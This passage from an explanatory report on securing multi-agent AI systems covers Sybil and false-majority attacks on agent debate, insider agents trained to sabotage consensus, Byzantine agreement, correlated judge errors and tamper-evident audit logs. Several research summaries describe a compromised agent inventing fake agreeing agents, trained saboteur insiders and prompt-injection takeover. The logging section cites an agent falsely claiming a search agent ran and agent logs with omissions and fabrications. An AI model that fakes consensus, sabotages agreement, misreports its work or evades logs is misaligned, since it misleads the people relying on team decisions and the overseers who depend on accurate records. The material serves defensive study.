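| Wrong answers overall | 0% | 56.66% |
| Output tokens overall | 26,947 | 85,102 |

An older attack, which tells an agent to keep repeating its last action, produced only 6.67% wrong answers on the same two sets. MAD-Spear also stayed effective when one agent in six was compromised instead of one in four. In a team whose agents all ran on the same Qwen model, accuracy on logical fallacies fell less, from 94% to 78%.

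The paper does not state how many questions the main tests had, but all the accuracy figures are multiples of one fifteenth, so there may have been only 15 in each set. With 15 questions, the drop in mathematics would still be far too large to explain by chance, but the drop on logical fallacies, from 13 correct answers to 7, would be only borderline statistically significant.

It is less clear how much the invented agents contributed, because the attack also took away the team's strongest member. Without any attack, a team of four Moonshot agents got only about 60% of mathematics answers right, compared with 93.33% for the mixed team. A fairer comparison would have the compromised agent give the same wrong answer once, under its own name. Cui and Du compared their attack only with the repetition attack, so they did not isolate the effect of a false majority. They observed that models trained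 to reason trusted their own first answers more, while ordinary models more often followed the others.

Fees and identity checks cannot prevent this attack, because the invented agents exist only as text inside a genuine member's message. Cui and Du suggest using logs to find the compromised agent and ignoring its later output. A simpler safeguard is to have the software, not the agent, attach the sender's name, mark where each message begins and ends, and count one answer per sender. The compromised agent could still claim that many others agree with it, but it would have only one vote.

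### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

The social network Moltbook shows how far agents can outnumber people. At the end of January 2026, the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site had 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each. Nothing limited how fast a person could register agents, so a short program could have added millions. The site also had no way to verify that an agent was an AI system, and people could post as agents.

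The average is a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner had. If one person had registered 500,000 agents, the others would have averaged about 59 each. Registered agents also may not have posted, so the ratio cannot show how many of the posts came from people with large fleets. The ratio alone does not support Wiz's conclusion that the site was largely humans operating fleets of bots.

An owner of many agents commits a Sybil attack by presenting them as separate parties to gain something, for instance by having them all vote for the same post. Simply using one agent for email, another for travel and a hundred to test software is not an attack. Moltbook had votes and a reputation score called karma, so a Sybil attack was possible there, but Wiz did not report that any owner had carried one out.

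### Fees, deposits and shared resources

A fee for each identity deters an attacker only if the total fees exceed the attack's gain. The last column of the table on buying a majority shows why one fee cannot suit every system. A team of nine honest agents would have to charge $100 per identity to protect a $1,000 decision, and that fee would also keep out most honest newcomers. If the attacker can use the same identities in ten such votes, the fee has to be ten times higher.

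A deposit is easier on honest members because they get it back when they leave. But an attacker who escapes detection gets it back too. If each of ten identities puts down $100 and has a 5% chance of losing it, the attacker's expected loss is only $50.

Attackers may also pay less than the listed price, because one resource can support several identities. Maleki and colleagues call this identity amortization. Suppose a resource such as a phone number costs $K$ and supports up to $m$ identities, and each identity has a further cost $c$ of its own. Then $g$ identities cost

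$$K\left\lceil \frac{g}{m} \right\rceil + g\,c$$

instead of $g(K+c)$. The researchers applied this idea to phone verification of Google accounts, using prices from 2013 and 2014. A code that verified one account cost $0.14. A SIM card cost $0.14 to $0.42 and could verify at least five. Sixty accounts would have cost $8.74 with separate codes but only $2.02 to $5.38 with shared SIM cards. Dealers did in fact sell verified accounts for as little as $0.085 each, less than the cost of verifying one account separately. The prices are too old to estimate what an attack would cost today, but the same saving is possible wherever identities can share a resource.

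Raising the wrong price can hurt honest users without affecting attackers. When SIM cards cost $0.42, a higher price for codes would have burdened people who needed one account, while attackers kept buying SIM cards. Limiting each number to three accounts would have removed the attackers' saving without raising the price of one account, though families or businesses with several accounts on one number would have had to pay more.

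Entry tests are another way to make extra identities harder to obtain. Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), in *Fortytwo*, describe their own network, in which AI systems run by different people answer questions and rank one another's answers. A newcomer has to solve test problems in its chosen subjects, which the network varies to prevent the reuse of memorised answers. Every identity takes its own tests, so an attacker with $k$ identities has to solve $k$ sets. In Maleki and colleagues' terms, the tests raise $c$, which identities cannot share.

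Larin and colleagues argue that the need to build competent systems greatly limits the scale of an attack. This is doubtful when an attacker can rent one competent model and use it for every identity. The attacker then pays only for the model use needed to pass the tests, and the network is safe only while that costs more than the attacker earns from the extra identities.

### Limits on registration

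Rate limits would have stopped a simple program from adding millions of agents to Moltbook in a short time, but they mainly delay attackers. If each owner account may register ten agents a day, someone with ten accounts can create 1,001 agents in eleven days. Attackers can also acquire more of whatever the limit applies to, such as accounts, phone numbers or network addresses.

Raising the number of servers allowed per network address can make a Sybil attack much cheaper. Tor, an anonymity network that passes traffic through volunteers' servers, raised its limit from two to eight in 2023. Maleki and colleagues estimate, from calculations rather than an observed attack, that this cut the cost of controlling a quarter of the servers that list Tor's hidden sites by between 8% and 72%, depending on how the price of an address compares with that of a server. Douceur warned in 2002 that systems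 that use addresses to tell members apart depend on whoever hands out the addresses, and that a seemingly unrelated change can undermine them.

### Counting people or owners

Proof of personhood aims to give each human one identity. In one version, people attend an event in person and each receives a credential. If all the events take place at the same time, this meets Douceur's requirement for simultaneous tests, because nobody can attend two events at once. All of a person's agents could then share one vote.

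This excludes people who cannot attend, and other versions may exclude those without identity papers or a suitable phone. Participants can also sell or lend their credentials, so an attacker may buy votes from real people. Somebody has to run the events and check the credentials, so the system again depends on a trusted issuer.

Owner binding instead links each agent to a person or company responsible for it. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a system in which the owner first passes an identity check like a bank's. A cryptographic proof then lets others confirm, without seeing the documents, that the check took place. The paper argues that this makes identities harder to obtain and owners accountable.

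Binding agents to their owners does not stop a Sybil attack if each agent still gets a vote. The threat model in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) includes a swarm of agents that each have a valid identity. Charlie can openly own four agents and still win the vote. The team has to count votes by owner, which on Moltbook would have meant about 17,000 votes instead of 1.5 million. An attacker can get around this by setting up several companies, or by using prompt injection to take control of other people's agents.

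Hiding the documents doesn't fully protect privacy either. If all of Alice's agents carry the same owner number, anyone who sees them on different sites can link their activity. Giving her a single number on each site, different from her numbers elsewhere, would prevent this and still let each site count her once. The issuer might still be able to connect the numbers, and a person making an anonymous complaint may have good reason not to trust the issuer.

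Counting by owner can also treat honest users unfairly. A company may own 200 agents that each act for a different employee. One vote per company makes all 200 employees share a single vote, but one vote per agent lets the company gain votes by creating more agents. If the decision concerns the employees' own meetings, the team could give each employee one vote after confirming that they exist. For a decision between companies, one vote per company makes more sense. Neither rule has to limit how many agents a user may run for ordinary work.

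### Members who always support one another

A team that does not know the owners can look for suspicious patterns in votes. Larin and colleagues record how often each member ranks another in the top half. For $N$ members ranking at random, the expected share is

$$\frac{N}{2(N-1)}$$

which is about 56% for ten members. The system reduces the weight of support above a threshold, typically 1.2 times the expected share, or 67% in this example. With the milder of their typical penalties, support from a member that ranks another in the top half every time keeps only about 3.6% of its weight.

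The formula ignores how good the answers are. If Alice's agent is the best in the team, honest members will also rank it in the top half every time, and their support will look suspicious. A better formula would compare each member's support for Alice's agent with the support that agent gets from everyone else. Even then, honest agents that run on the same model may favour one another's answers, and an attacker's identities may support one another only when a vote is close.

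As with coalition advantage, testing every pair causes false alarms. In a network of 1,000 members, a test that wrongly flags one in 1,000 honest pairs would flag about 500 pairs. Automatically punishing everyone flagged would harm many honest members. The network could instead ask flagged members to prove that they have different owners, so that only a small part of the membership would give up some privacy.

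## Redundancy: when several agents are a check on one another

Redundancy means giving the same question to several agents, so that one bad answer does not decide the result. Suppose five agents check whether a room is free, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.2)^k(0.8)^{5-k} \approx 0.058$$

If five agents each err 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, majority voting cuts the error rate to 5.8%. But if all five err together, perhaps because they are copies of one model reading the same page, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time.

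An attacker who controls one of the five agents can undo most of the benefit. If the compromised agent always votes for the wrong answer, the vote fails whenever at least two of the four honest agents make a mistake, which happens 18.1% of the time. With two compromised agents, it fails 48.8% of the time. These figures assume a yes-or-no question. When there are many possible wrong answers, honest agents' mistakes may be spread across different answers instead of adding to the attacker's votes.

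### How many votes a panel contains

Statisticians describe the loss from shared errors with an effective number of votes. If $m$ agents' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ between pairs, the panel is worth about

$$m_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+\rho(m-1)}$$

independent agents. At $\rho = 0$ every agent counts fully, and at $\rho = 1$ the whole panel counts as one. In between, the number can never exceed $1/\rho$. At a correlation of 0.2, even a thousand agents are worth fewer than five independent ones.

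In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models from seven model families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other. Their nine votes were equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.33 to 0.44, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best single member. Weighting the votes differently could not recover the missing information. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed.

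Using different models reduces the correlation between agents' errors but does not remove it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports an average error correlation of 0.24 between different models, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among models that shared a developer or base architecture, and among more accurate models. Replacing weak agents with strong ones may therefore make a team more accurate but its agents' errors less independent.

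All these studies used ordinary questions. An attacker can look for inputs that cause errors in many models at once, so errors may be more strongly correlated during an attack than in these studies.

### Why agreement needs more than a simple majority

A malicious member can also tell different colleagues different things. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals who surround a city and must agree on one plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. Researchers now call a member that may behave in any way "Byzantine". A good method ensures that when one member sends a value to the rest, all honest recipients act on the same value, and that if the sender is honest, they act on the value it sent.

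Without signed messages, $n$ members can guarantee this in the presence of $f$ traitors only if

$$n \ge 3f+1$$

The smallest case explains why. Suppose Alice's agent announces a meeting time to Bob's and Charlie's agents, which then compare what they heard.

- If Charlie's agent is the traitor, Alice's agent says 9:00 to both, and Charlie's agent falsely tells Bob's that it heard 15:00.
- If Alice's agent is the traitor, it says 9:00 to Bob's agent and 15:00 to Charlie's, and Charlie's agent truthfully reports 15:00.

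Bob's agent has to book 9:00 when Alice's agent is honest. It receives the same messages when Alice's agent is lying, so it books 9:00 in that case too. By the same reasoning, Charlie's agent then books 15:00, and the two honest agents end up with different times.

A fourth agent solves the problem. Each of the three recipients now compares three reports of what Alice's agent said. If Alice's agent is honest, at least two of the reports are correct. If Alice's agent is the traitor, the three recipients are all honest, so they share the same three reports and reach the same result by applying the same rule. The limit for larger teams follows from the case of three. If some method let $3f$ members withstand $f$ traitors, three members could each simulate a third of that team and so withstand one traitor, which is impossible.

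This limit applies even if every recipient knows who sent each message, so giving each pair of agents a separate secret key is not enough. Bob's agent could have computed the authentication code on Alice's message itself, so it can't use that code to convince Charlie's agent that the message is real. Digital signatures solve this because any agent can check them, and Charlie's agent cannot forge one from Alice's agent. If Alice's agent signs messages giving two different times, Bob's and Charlie's agents can show each other those messages and fall back on an agreed default.

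With signatures, honest members can agree on the same message however many traitors there are. A majority vote still requires honest members to outnumber traitors, and $2f+1$ members are enough to withstand $f$ traitors when messages are signed (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, 1980). A team of ten can thus withstand three traitors without signatures and four with them. A shared board also stops a member from telling different colleagues different things, as long as whoever runs the server shows everyone the same posts.

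The methods of Lamport and colleagues need $f+1$ rounds of messages and up to $(n-1)(n-2)\cdots(n-f-1)$ messages to distribute one member's value with this guarantee. For ten members and three traitors, that is up to 3,024 messages, though ordinary software could relay them without calling a language model.

False identities break the limit sooner than they win a vote. If $h$ honest members face $s$ identities that belong to one attacker, the team has $h+s$ members and $s$ traitors, so the condition becomes

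$$h + s \ge 3s + 1, \quad \text{or} \quad h \ge 2s+1$$

Ten honest members can tolerate four false identities, because that requires at least 13 members in total and the group has 14. A fifth false identity brings the group to 15, but tolerating five requires 16. The attacker would need eleven false identities to outvote the ten honest members. If members sign their messages, breaking the guarantee of agreement takes ten false identities instead of five. Beyond the limit, some attack can prevent agreement, but a particular attacker may not find it.

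Agents can also agree on a false value. Lamport and colleagues point out that their solution only ensures that all working processors use the same input, and that an important input should come from several separate devices, such as more than one radar. If all ten scheduling agents have read the planted web page about the Computer Science Building, they can all agree on the false closing time of 14:00.

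### Insiders who block agreement

The classical results assume that honest members follow an exact procedure, but language-model agents are often just told to reach agreement. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether that instruction is enough. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the team had 50 rounds to agree on any one of the honest agents' starting numbers.

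Even without any attacker, only 41.6% of runs succeeded. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in teams of four to 33.3% in teams of sixteen. Warning the agents that some members might be malicious also lowered the success rate. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of runs without the warning and 59.1% with it, so a general instruction to be suspicious may cause some of the harm that an attacker would.

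The researchers then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones. Success fell further, usually because the agents ran out of time and rarely because the honest ones settled on a corrupted value. This happened even though the attackers could not send different messages to different agents, the ability that makes the classical problem so hard. The stopping rule probably helped the attackers, because two-thirds of all agents had to vote to stop. With four malicious agents among twelve, that means eight votes, so if the attackers always vote to continue, one hesitant honest agent can keep the discussion going.

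An insider can thus use an integrity safeguard to cause a denial of service. A time limit with a default outcome, such as keeping last week's schedule, would end the discussion, but it would also reward any attacker who prefers that schedule.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, tried to train an insider agent to sabotage consensus more effectively. Three honest GPT-4o agents and the insider moved along a line of 21 positions, and the honest agents had ten rounds to meet at one position. The honest agents had different personalities, such as stubborn or suggestible. The researchers first trained a small model to predict how each type would move, then used that model to train the insider, which chose its position in each round.

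| Fourth agent | Runs in which the honest agents met | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 95% | 4.32 |
| Insider with a hidden instruction | 86% | 4.56 |
| Trained insider | 83% | 4.91 |

Each row covers 500 runs, so an insider almost certainly makes agreement less likely. The evidence that training helps the insider is weaker, because the gap between the two insiders is only about 1.3 standard errors. Results also varied with the agents' personalities. With two stubborn agents and a suggestible one, the trained insider cut the success rate from 96% to 70%, but when a neutral agent replaced the suggestible one, the rate rose from 82% to 96%. Chance may explain part of that rise, since each combination had only 50 runs. Sun and colleagues call their results preliminary.

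### Filters and votes that tolerate hostile members

Some of these failures come from asking language models to do what ordinary software does better. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) had 15 honest agents try to agree on a number while a growing group of malicious agents pulled towards the two ends of the range. The agents ran on Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, and often failed to agree even where, by the classical limit, a suitable method exists.

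The researchers then added a filter that sorts the proposals in each round, removes the $f$ lowest and the $f$ highest, and passes the rest to the model. With at most $f$ malicious agents, every remaining number lies within the range of the honest proposals. Agreement rose to about 100%. It stayed at 100% when the filter was set for six attackers but there were only zero, two or four, with ten trials for each setting, so a defender may need only a rough upper limit on the number of attackers.

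The filter kept working even beyond the classical limit, largely because the malicious agents did not know about it and proposed extreme numbers, which it is designed to remove. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker could evade it by proposing values within the range of the honest agents' answers. The filter also needs answers that software can sort, but most messages between agents are free text.

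Scoring the answers is one way to turn text into numbers. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, describe DecentLLMs, a system in which some agents write answers and others score each answer on five criteria. The system combines the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. With a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. If three honest evaluators give an answer 90, 92 and 95 and two hostile ones give it 0, the average drops to 55.4 but the median is 90.

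On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs chose a correct answer 71 times. Jo and Park compare this with 64 for a two-thirds vote and 50 for a majority vote on a leader's proposal. They estimated those two figures by assuming that each vote would accept an answer of a particular rank, and did not run the votes.

To test resistance to attack, the researchers added hostile evaluators to eight honest ones on a single question. The hostile evaluators gave full marks to a malicious answer and none to the others. With three or more hostile evaluators, the malicious answer ranked above some honest answers. The system still chose a correct answer with up to six, but with seven it chose the malicious one. This matches the researchers' stated limit for the method, but one question is little evidence, and the malicious answer was easy to recognise because it contained advertisements and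 altered numbers.

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), each agent scores every answer it receives, discards up to $F$ of the answers it rates below its own, and revises its own answer using the rest. The paper compares this method with one that gives more weight to agents that report high confidence. A malicious agent can exploit the confidence-based method by claiming to be certain.

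In one test, four honest agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and three malicious agents worked on competition mathematics problems. After six rounds, the honest agents' majority answer was correct on 93.3% of problems when they judged for themselves, but on only 10% when they relied on reported confidence. A team should not let agents set the weight of their own votes.

However, the honest agents had all been right on every problem before they exchanged any messages. A simple vote on those first answers would have been correct every time, by four votes to three. Discussion lowered their accuracy by 6.7 points, even with the better defence. With seven agents and six rounds, the method also needs $7 \times (1 + 2 \times 6) = 91$ calls to the model per question, compared with seven for the vote.

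Discussion did help when some honest agents were weak. One test used four stronger agents, two weaker ones and one malicious one, all running on small models. The weaker agents' accuracy rose from about 43% to between 55% and 60%, and the stronger agents' rose from 68% to about 71%. So a team of capable agents may do best to vote before any discussion, while a mixed team can gain from discussion if agents judge the answers themselves. Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of attack, on questions with a definite answer. An overconfident agent could also give correct answers low scores and discard them.

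### More reports without more evidence

Voting schemes count agents, but several agents may be repeating one piece of evidence. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, defines when an extra report is worthless. Let $\Theta$ be the unknown fact, $R$ the reports already received and $Z$ a new report. The new report is an "epistemic Sybil" if

$$I(\Theta; Z \mid R) = 0$$

where $I$ is the information that $Z$ adds about $\Theta$ for somebody who already has $R$. The report may come from a different agent, use different words and offer a new argument. Nobody has to be dishonest either, since an orchestrator creates such reports whenever it sends one document to several agents and counts their summaries separately.

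Bara proves that no rule that sees only the reports can always detect this. Suppose a report is right 70% of the time, yes and no were equally likely beforehand, and two reports both say yes. If the second is a copy of the first, the probability of yes is still 70%. If the two are independent, it is

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2} \approx 84.5\%$$

The rule receives the same two reports in both cases, so it has to give the same probability. Even the best compromise, about 77.2%, is wrong by 7.2 points each time. Similar wording can still be a useful clue, but the theorem implies that it will sometimes mislead.

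Counting each source exactly once would also be a mistake, because an agent may overlook or misread part of a document and a second reading can correct the error. But the readings together cannot contain more information about the fact than the document does.

To measure the effect, Bara had a small Haiku-class model read memos about fictional companies and work out their quarterly revenue from three figures. Each memo was slightly wrong about the true revenue. A simple method combined the model's answers as if they were independent and calculated a range that should contain the truth 95% of the time. The range contained the truth in 94.0% of 300 cases with one answer per company, but in only 26.3% with 32 answers from the same memo. The extra answers had narrowed the range without making the estimate much more accurate.

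Bara then kept the number of answers at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them. The simple method's range contained the truth in 40.0% of cases with one memo and in 92.7% with 16 separate memos. The harm therefore came from treating reports with a common source as independent, not from the large number of reports.

A common remedy is to merge reports that look alike. Bara tested this by varying the wording of the agents' explanations independently of the number of source memos behind them. The software grouped four reports by similarity and counted each group as one source. Different wording raised the average number of groups by 1.425, while going from one source memo to four raised it by only 0.040, which is indistinguishable from no change. With a threshold chosen to balance performance across the test conditions, the software wrongly merged 62% of similarly worded pairs from different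 sources and wrongly separated 85% of differently worded pairs from the same source. The explanations came from fixed templates written for this test, so ordinary reports may be easier to sort. However, an attacker can reword a false claim as easily as Bara reworded the explanations.

### How much 32 readings are worth

The formula for the effective number of votes also applies here, and Bara shows that it is exact in a simple model where agents report on the same document. A report can be wrong because the document is wrong or because the agent misread it. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the document's error and $\nu^2$ the variance of the reading error. If different agents' reading errors are independent, the correlation between two reports is $\rho = \sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\nu^2)$.

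The reading errors in the experiment were far from independent, with a correlation $\gamma$ of 0.719. It is tempting to put this number into the formula as $\rho$, which would make 32 readings worth about 1.4 independent reports. But $\gamma$ describes only the reading errors and leaves out the error in the memo, which every reading shares completely. The right value is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2+\gamma\nu^2}{\sigma^2+\nu^2}$$

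Bara estimated $\sigma^2$ at 2,518.7 and $\nu^2$ at 5,107.8, which gives a correlation of about 0.81.

| Errors that the calculation treats as shared | $\rho$ | Worth of 32 readings |
|---|---|---|
| The memo's error only | 0.33 | 2.8 independent reports |
| The memo's error and the correlated part of the reading errors | 0.81 | 1.2 independent reports |

Thirty-two readings are thus worth barely more than one. When Bara's software allowed for both kinds of shared error, its stated range contained the truth in 94.0% to 95.3% of cases, whatever the number of readings. When it accounted only for which reports came from the same memo, the figure fell as low as 85.0%. Bara chose the fuller correction after seeing the simpler one fail, but estimated its values from separate data. The experiment used a single small model and one type of artificial memo, so the value of 0.81 should not be applied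 to other teams.

Misreading a document and relying on a document that is wrong need different remedies. Agents that run on different models may misread a document in different ways, but they will all repeat its errors. To catch a wrong closing time on the Computer Science Building's web page, one agent could read the page while another asks the building's office. The team also has to know where each report came from, and provenance records may be incomplete or false. Two documents may share a source that nobody recorded. If independent evidence counts for more, an agent that wants to win an argument also has a reason to hide that its evidence is second-hand.

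### What redundancy does to each class of attack

Redundancy can make exfiltration easier, because every agent that checks an answer may need the data behind it. Suppose an attacker's question gets an agent to reveal Alice's preferences 5% of the time. If five agents hold them and respond independently, the chance that at least one reveals them is

$$1-(1-0.05)^5 \approx 22.6\%$$

If the five agents always respond alike, the chance of a leak stays at 5%. So independence, which makes a majority vote reliable, also makes a secret harder to keep, because the attacker needs only one agent to reveal it.

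Redundancy's effect on denial of service depends on how many answers the team waits for. If each of five agents independently stalls 5% of the time, a team that needs all five answers stalls 22.6% of the time, while a team that can act on any three stalls about 0.1% of the time. In both cases, all five agents use compute to read any filler an attacker posts.

| Attack | Where redundancy helps | Where it does not help, or does harm |
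|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration | It does not help | Each extra agent that holds the data is another one that can leak it |
| Poisoning | The false content reaches a minority of the agents | All agents read the same source, or share the flaw that the content exploits |
| Spoofing | An impostor takes the place of one voter among several | The impostor controls most of the voters, or the channel that carries the votes |
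| Denial of service | The team can act without the agents that stall | The decision needs near-unanimity, or cost is the attacker's aim |
| Collusion | The colluders are few enough for honest members to outvote them | The harm lies in choices that the team never votes on |
| Sybil coalition | The team counts owners instead of identities | Every identity gets a vote |

Data minimisation limits the added risk of leaks. For example, an agent that checks for clashes at 9:00 needs to know only who is busy then.

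## Audit logs: reconstructing who did what

In the earlier example of poisoned memory, Alice's agent moved a 15:00 meeting because of a false closing time. To find out how this happened, an investigator needs an audit log, a lasting record of the team's messages and actions. A good log lets them trace the change to the memory entry, then to Bob's agent, and finally to the web page that a stranger edited.

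### What to record

A log of final outputs would contain the new schedule but not the reason for it. Outputs can also misdescribe the work behind them. Bappy and colleagues found a run in which an agent said its conclusion came from an investigation by its search agent, but the full record shows that no search agent ran.

| Record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, with sender and recipient | Bob's agent tells Alice's agent when the building closes | Who told whom |
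| Context | All the text that Alice's agent had loaded when it moved the meeting | What could have influenced the decision |
| Memory writes and reads | Bob's agent saves the closing time, and Alice's agent retrieves it | Where a claim came from and who used it |
| Tool calls and results | The calendar confirms the new time | What actually changed |
| Approvals | Alice allows changes to this week's meetings | Whether the agent had permission |
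| Versions | The model, instructions and tools in use | Whether somebody can run the task again |

The context is easy to leave out of logs because it is long, but investigators need it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 184 logs of failed tasks that contained only what the agents wrote. In at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably tell what had caused the failure. The researchers then collected complete records of 220 failures and had a language model investigate them. The model identified the step that caused the failure in 30% of cases with the complete records, and in 17% without the agents' inputs and the description of the team.

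*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log with separate fields for what an agent proposed, what the software ran and what changed as a result. Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated incident, a keyword search for safety checks in a plain log returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant. A search of the matching field returned only that entry.

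Their log leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because it may be confidential and providers may forbid customers to store it. Leaving it out can make motives harder to establish. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' reasoning was important evidence of why they attacked. When agents exchange hidden vectors, a log can store the vectors, but an investigator cannot read them.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the system. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular question about what an agent did.

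### Linking the entries

Whoever can write to an ordinary log may also be able to rewrite it. A hash chain makes changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, a small change in the text gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same hash. If $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$ and $h_{i-1}$ the hash of the entry before, the new entry's hash is

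$$h_i = H(i, e_i, h_{i-1})$$

The first entry uses an agreed starting value in place of an earlier hash. Real hashes are much longer than the invented ones in this example:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob's agent reads the building's web page | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Bob's agent saves "closes at 14:00" to memory | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | Alice's agent retrieves that memory | b940 | 25fa |
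| 4 | Alice's agent moves the 15:00 meeting | 25fa | e18d |

Suppose somebody later changes entry 2 to say that Charlie's agent saved the closing time. The hash of the altered entry is 03d7, but entry 3 still lists b940 as the previous hash. Anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch.

An attacker who can rewrite the whole log can avoid this by also recomputing entries 3 and 4. The new chain is consistent, but it ends in a different hash, say 41be. Only someone who kept the original final hash, e18d, can tell that the log has changed.

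The method is much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents, and to Schneier and Kelsey, who used it to protect entries written before an attacker takes over a machine. It also takes little time and storage. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, recording an event in the full system typically took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log.

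### What the chain does not reveal

If somebody deletes the last entry in a log, the earlier entries still form a valid chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by editing or deleting entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain exposed every change except those to the last entry. Sealing the log in batches of 100, with one hash for each batch, exposed those too. But neither method could detect a fork, in which the operator keeps two valid versions of the log and shows them to different people.

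Another party must hold a copy of the latest hash to catch a fork or a complete rewrite. The hash doesn't reveal the log's contents, so the other party need not see any private data. An attacker can still change events recorded since the team last sent a hash, so sending hashes more often limits the damage. If a team records one event per second and sends a hash every 100 events, an attacker who takes over the machine can rewrite up to 100 seconds of history. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) suggests that high-risk systems send a hash after every privileged action.

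The other party should be independent of whoever runs the log, since otherwise readers still have to trust the operator, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their hashes on a blockchain, for an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events. They consider this worthwhile mainly for organisations in a dispute that have not agreed on anyone to trust. Within one organisation, storage that nobody can overwrite is enough. A hash cannot restore a lost log, so somebody also needs to keep a full copy.

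Copies of a log cannot recover an event that the log never recorded. Zhao reports on a preprint, *Hearsay*, that tested a log kept by an agent's own software. The researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications, and the log's hash chain flagged none of them. The software computes the chain from whatever it writes, so the hashes of an incomplete record are still correct. A log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

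A second record, kept by a system the agent does not control, can expose the omission. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, a firm's agent keeps a signed, chained log that lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses. Someone who examined only that log would find nothing wrong, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four such emails from the same account.

The case also shows that it is easier to refute a claim with a log than to support one. The firm says that a person approves every external email. One external email with no recorded approval refutes this if the record of approvals is complete. To support the claim, the firm needs a record that would have included any external email sent without approval.

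The chain also protects false statements. If Charlie's agent writes that it phoned the building's office, the log preserves that statement whether or not the call took place. The same problem arises when an agent records the approvals for its own actions. According to the agent's log in Zhao's case, a user confirmed one email in the chat window, but the server that issues permissions holds no matching approval. The log shows only that the agent's software recorded a confirmation under that user's name.

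### Why the log needs authenticated senders

The agent may have sent the fourth email in Zhao's case by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have sent the email from the same account. Because the account is shared, we can't tell from the gateway's record which happened, so blaming the agent would be a guess.

If a team identifies agents by their position in the workflow, its logs attribute any answer from an impostor to the genuine agent. A hash chain protects log entries only against later changes, so it doesn't correct the wrong name. The log should therefore include each message's signature, and the team should keep old public keys so that investigators can recheck the signatures.

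In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the record of each delegated action includes the hash of the request in the other agent's log, which shows who asked whom. An investigator can then follow a task from agent to agent, even across companies, if every company discloses its part of the record.

### Finding the agent and the step

Attribution means finding the agent and the step that caused a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the cause as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. Let $\tau$ be the run, with $Z(\tau) = 1$ if it fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected. The agent and step to find are then

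$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)} \{\, t : Z(\tau) = 1,\ Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0 \,\}$$

For the moved meeting, this is probably the step at which Bob's agent saved the closing time without checking it. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the failure to another agent if that agent had the job of catching such errors and missed this one. Both rules help a developer decide what to repair, but the developer couldn't use either to identify the stranger who edited the web page.

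Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains the 184 logs that Chen and colleagues later examined. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best accuracy language models reached was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

Results have since improved. One part of the benchmark has 126 logs from teams that an algorithm designed. The other part, which is harder, has 58 longer logs from a team that people designed.

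| Method | Algorithm-designed teams: agent | Algorithm-designed teams: step | Human-designed team: agent | Human-designed team: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | | 15.1% | | 4.6% |
| StepFinder | | 29.6% | | 23.0% |
| ReCast | | 45.4% | | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, reading step by step | 54.4% | 42.4% | 58.6% | 25.9% |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs, with Claude Opus 5 | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

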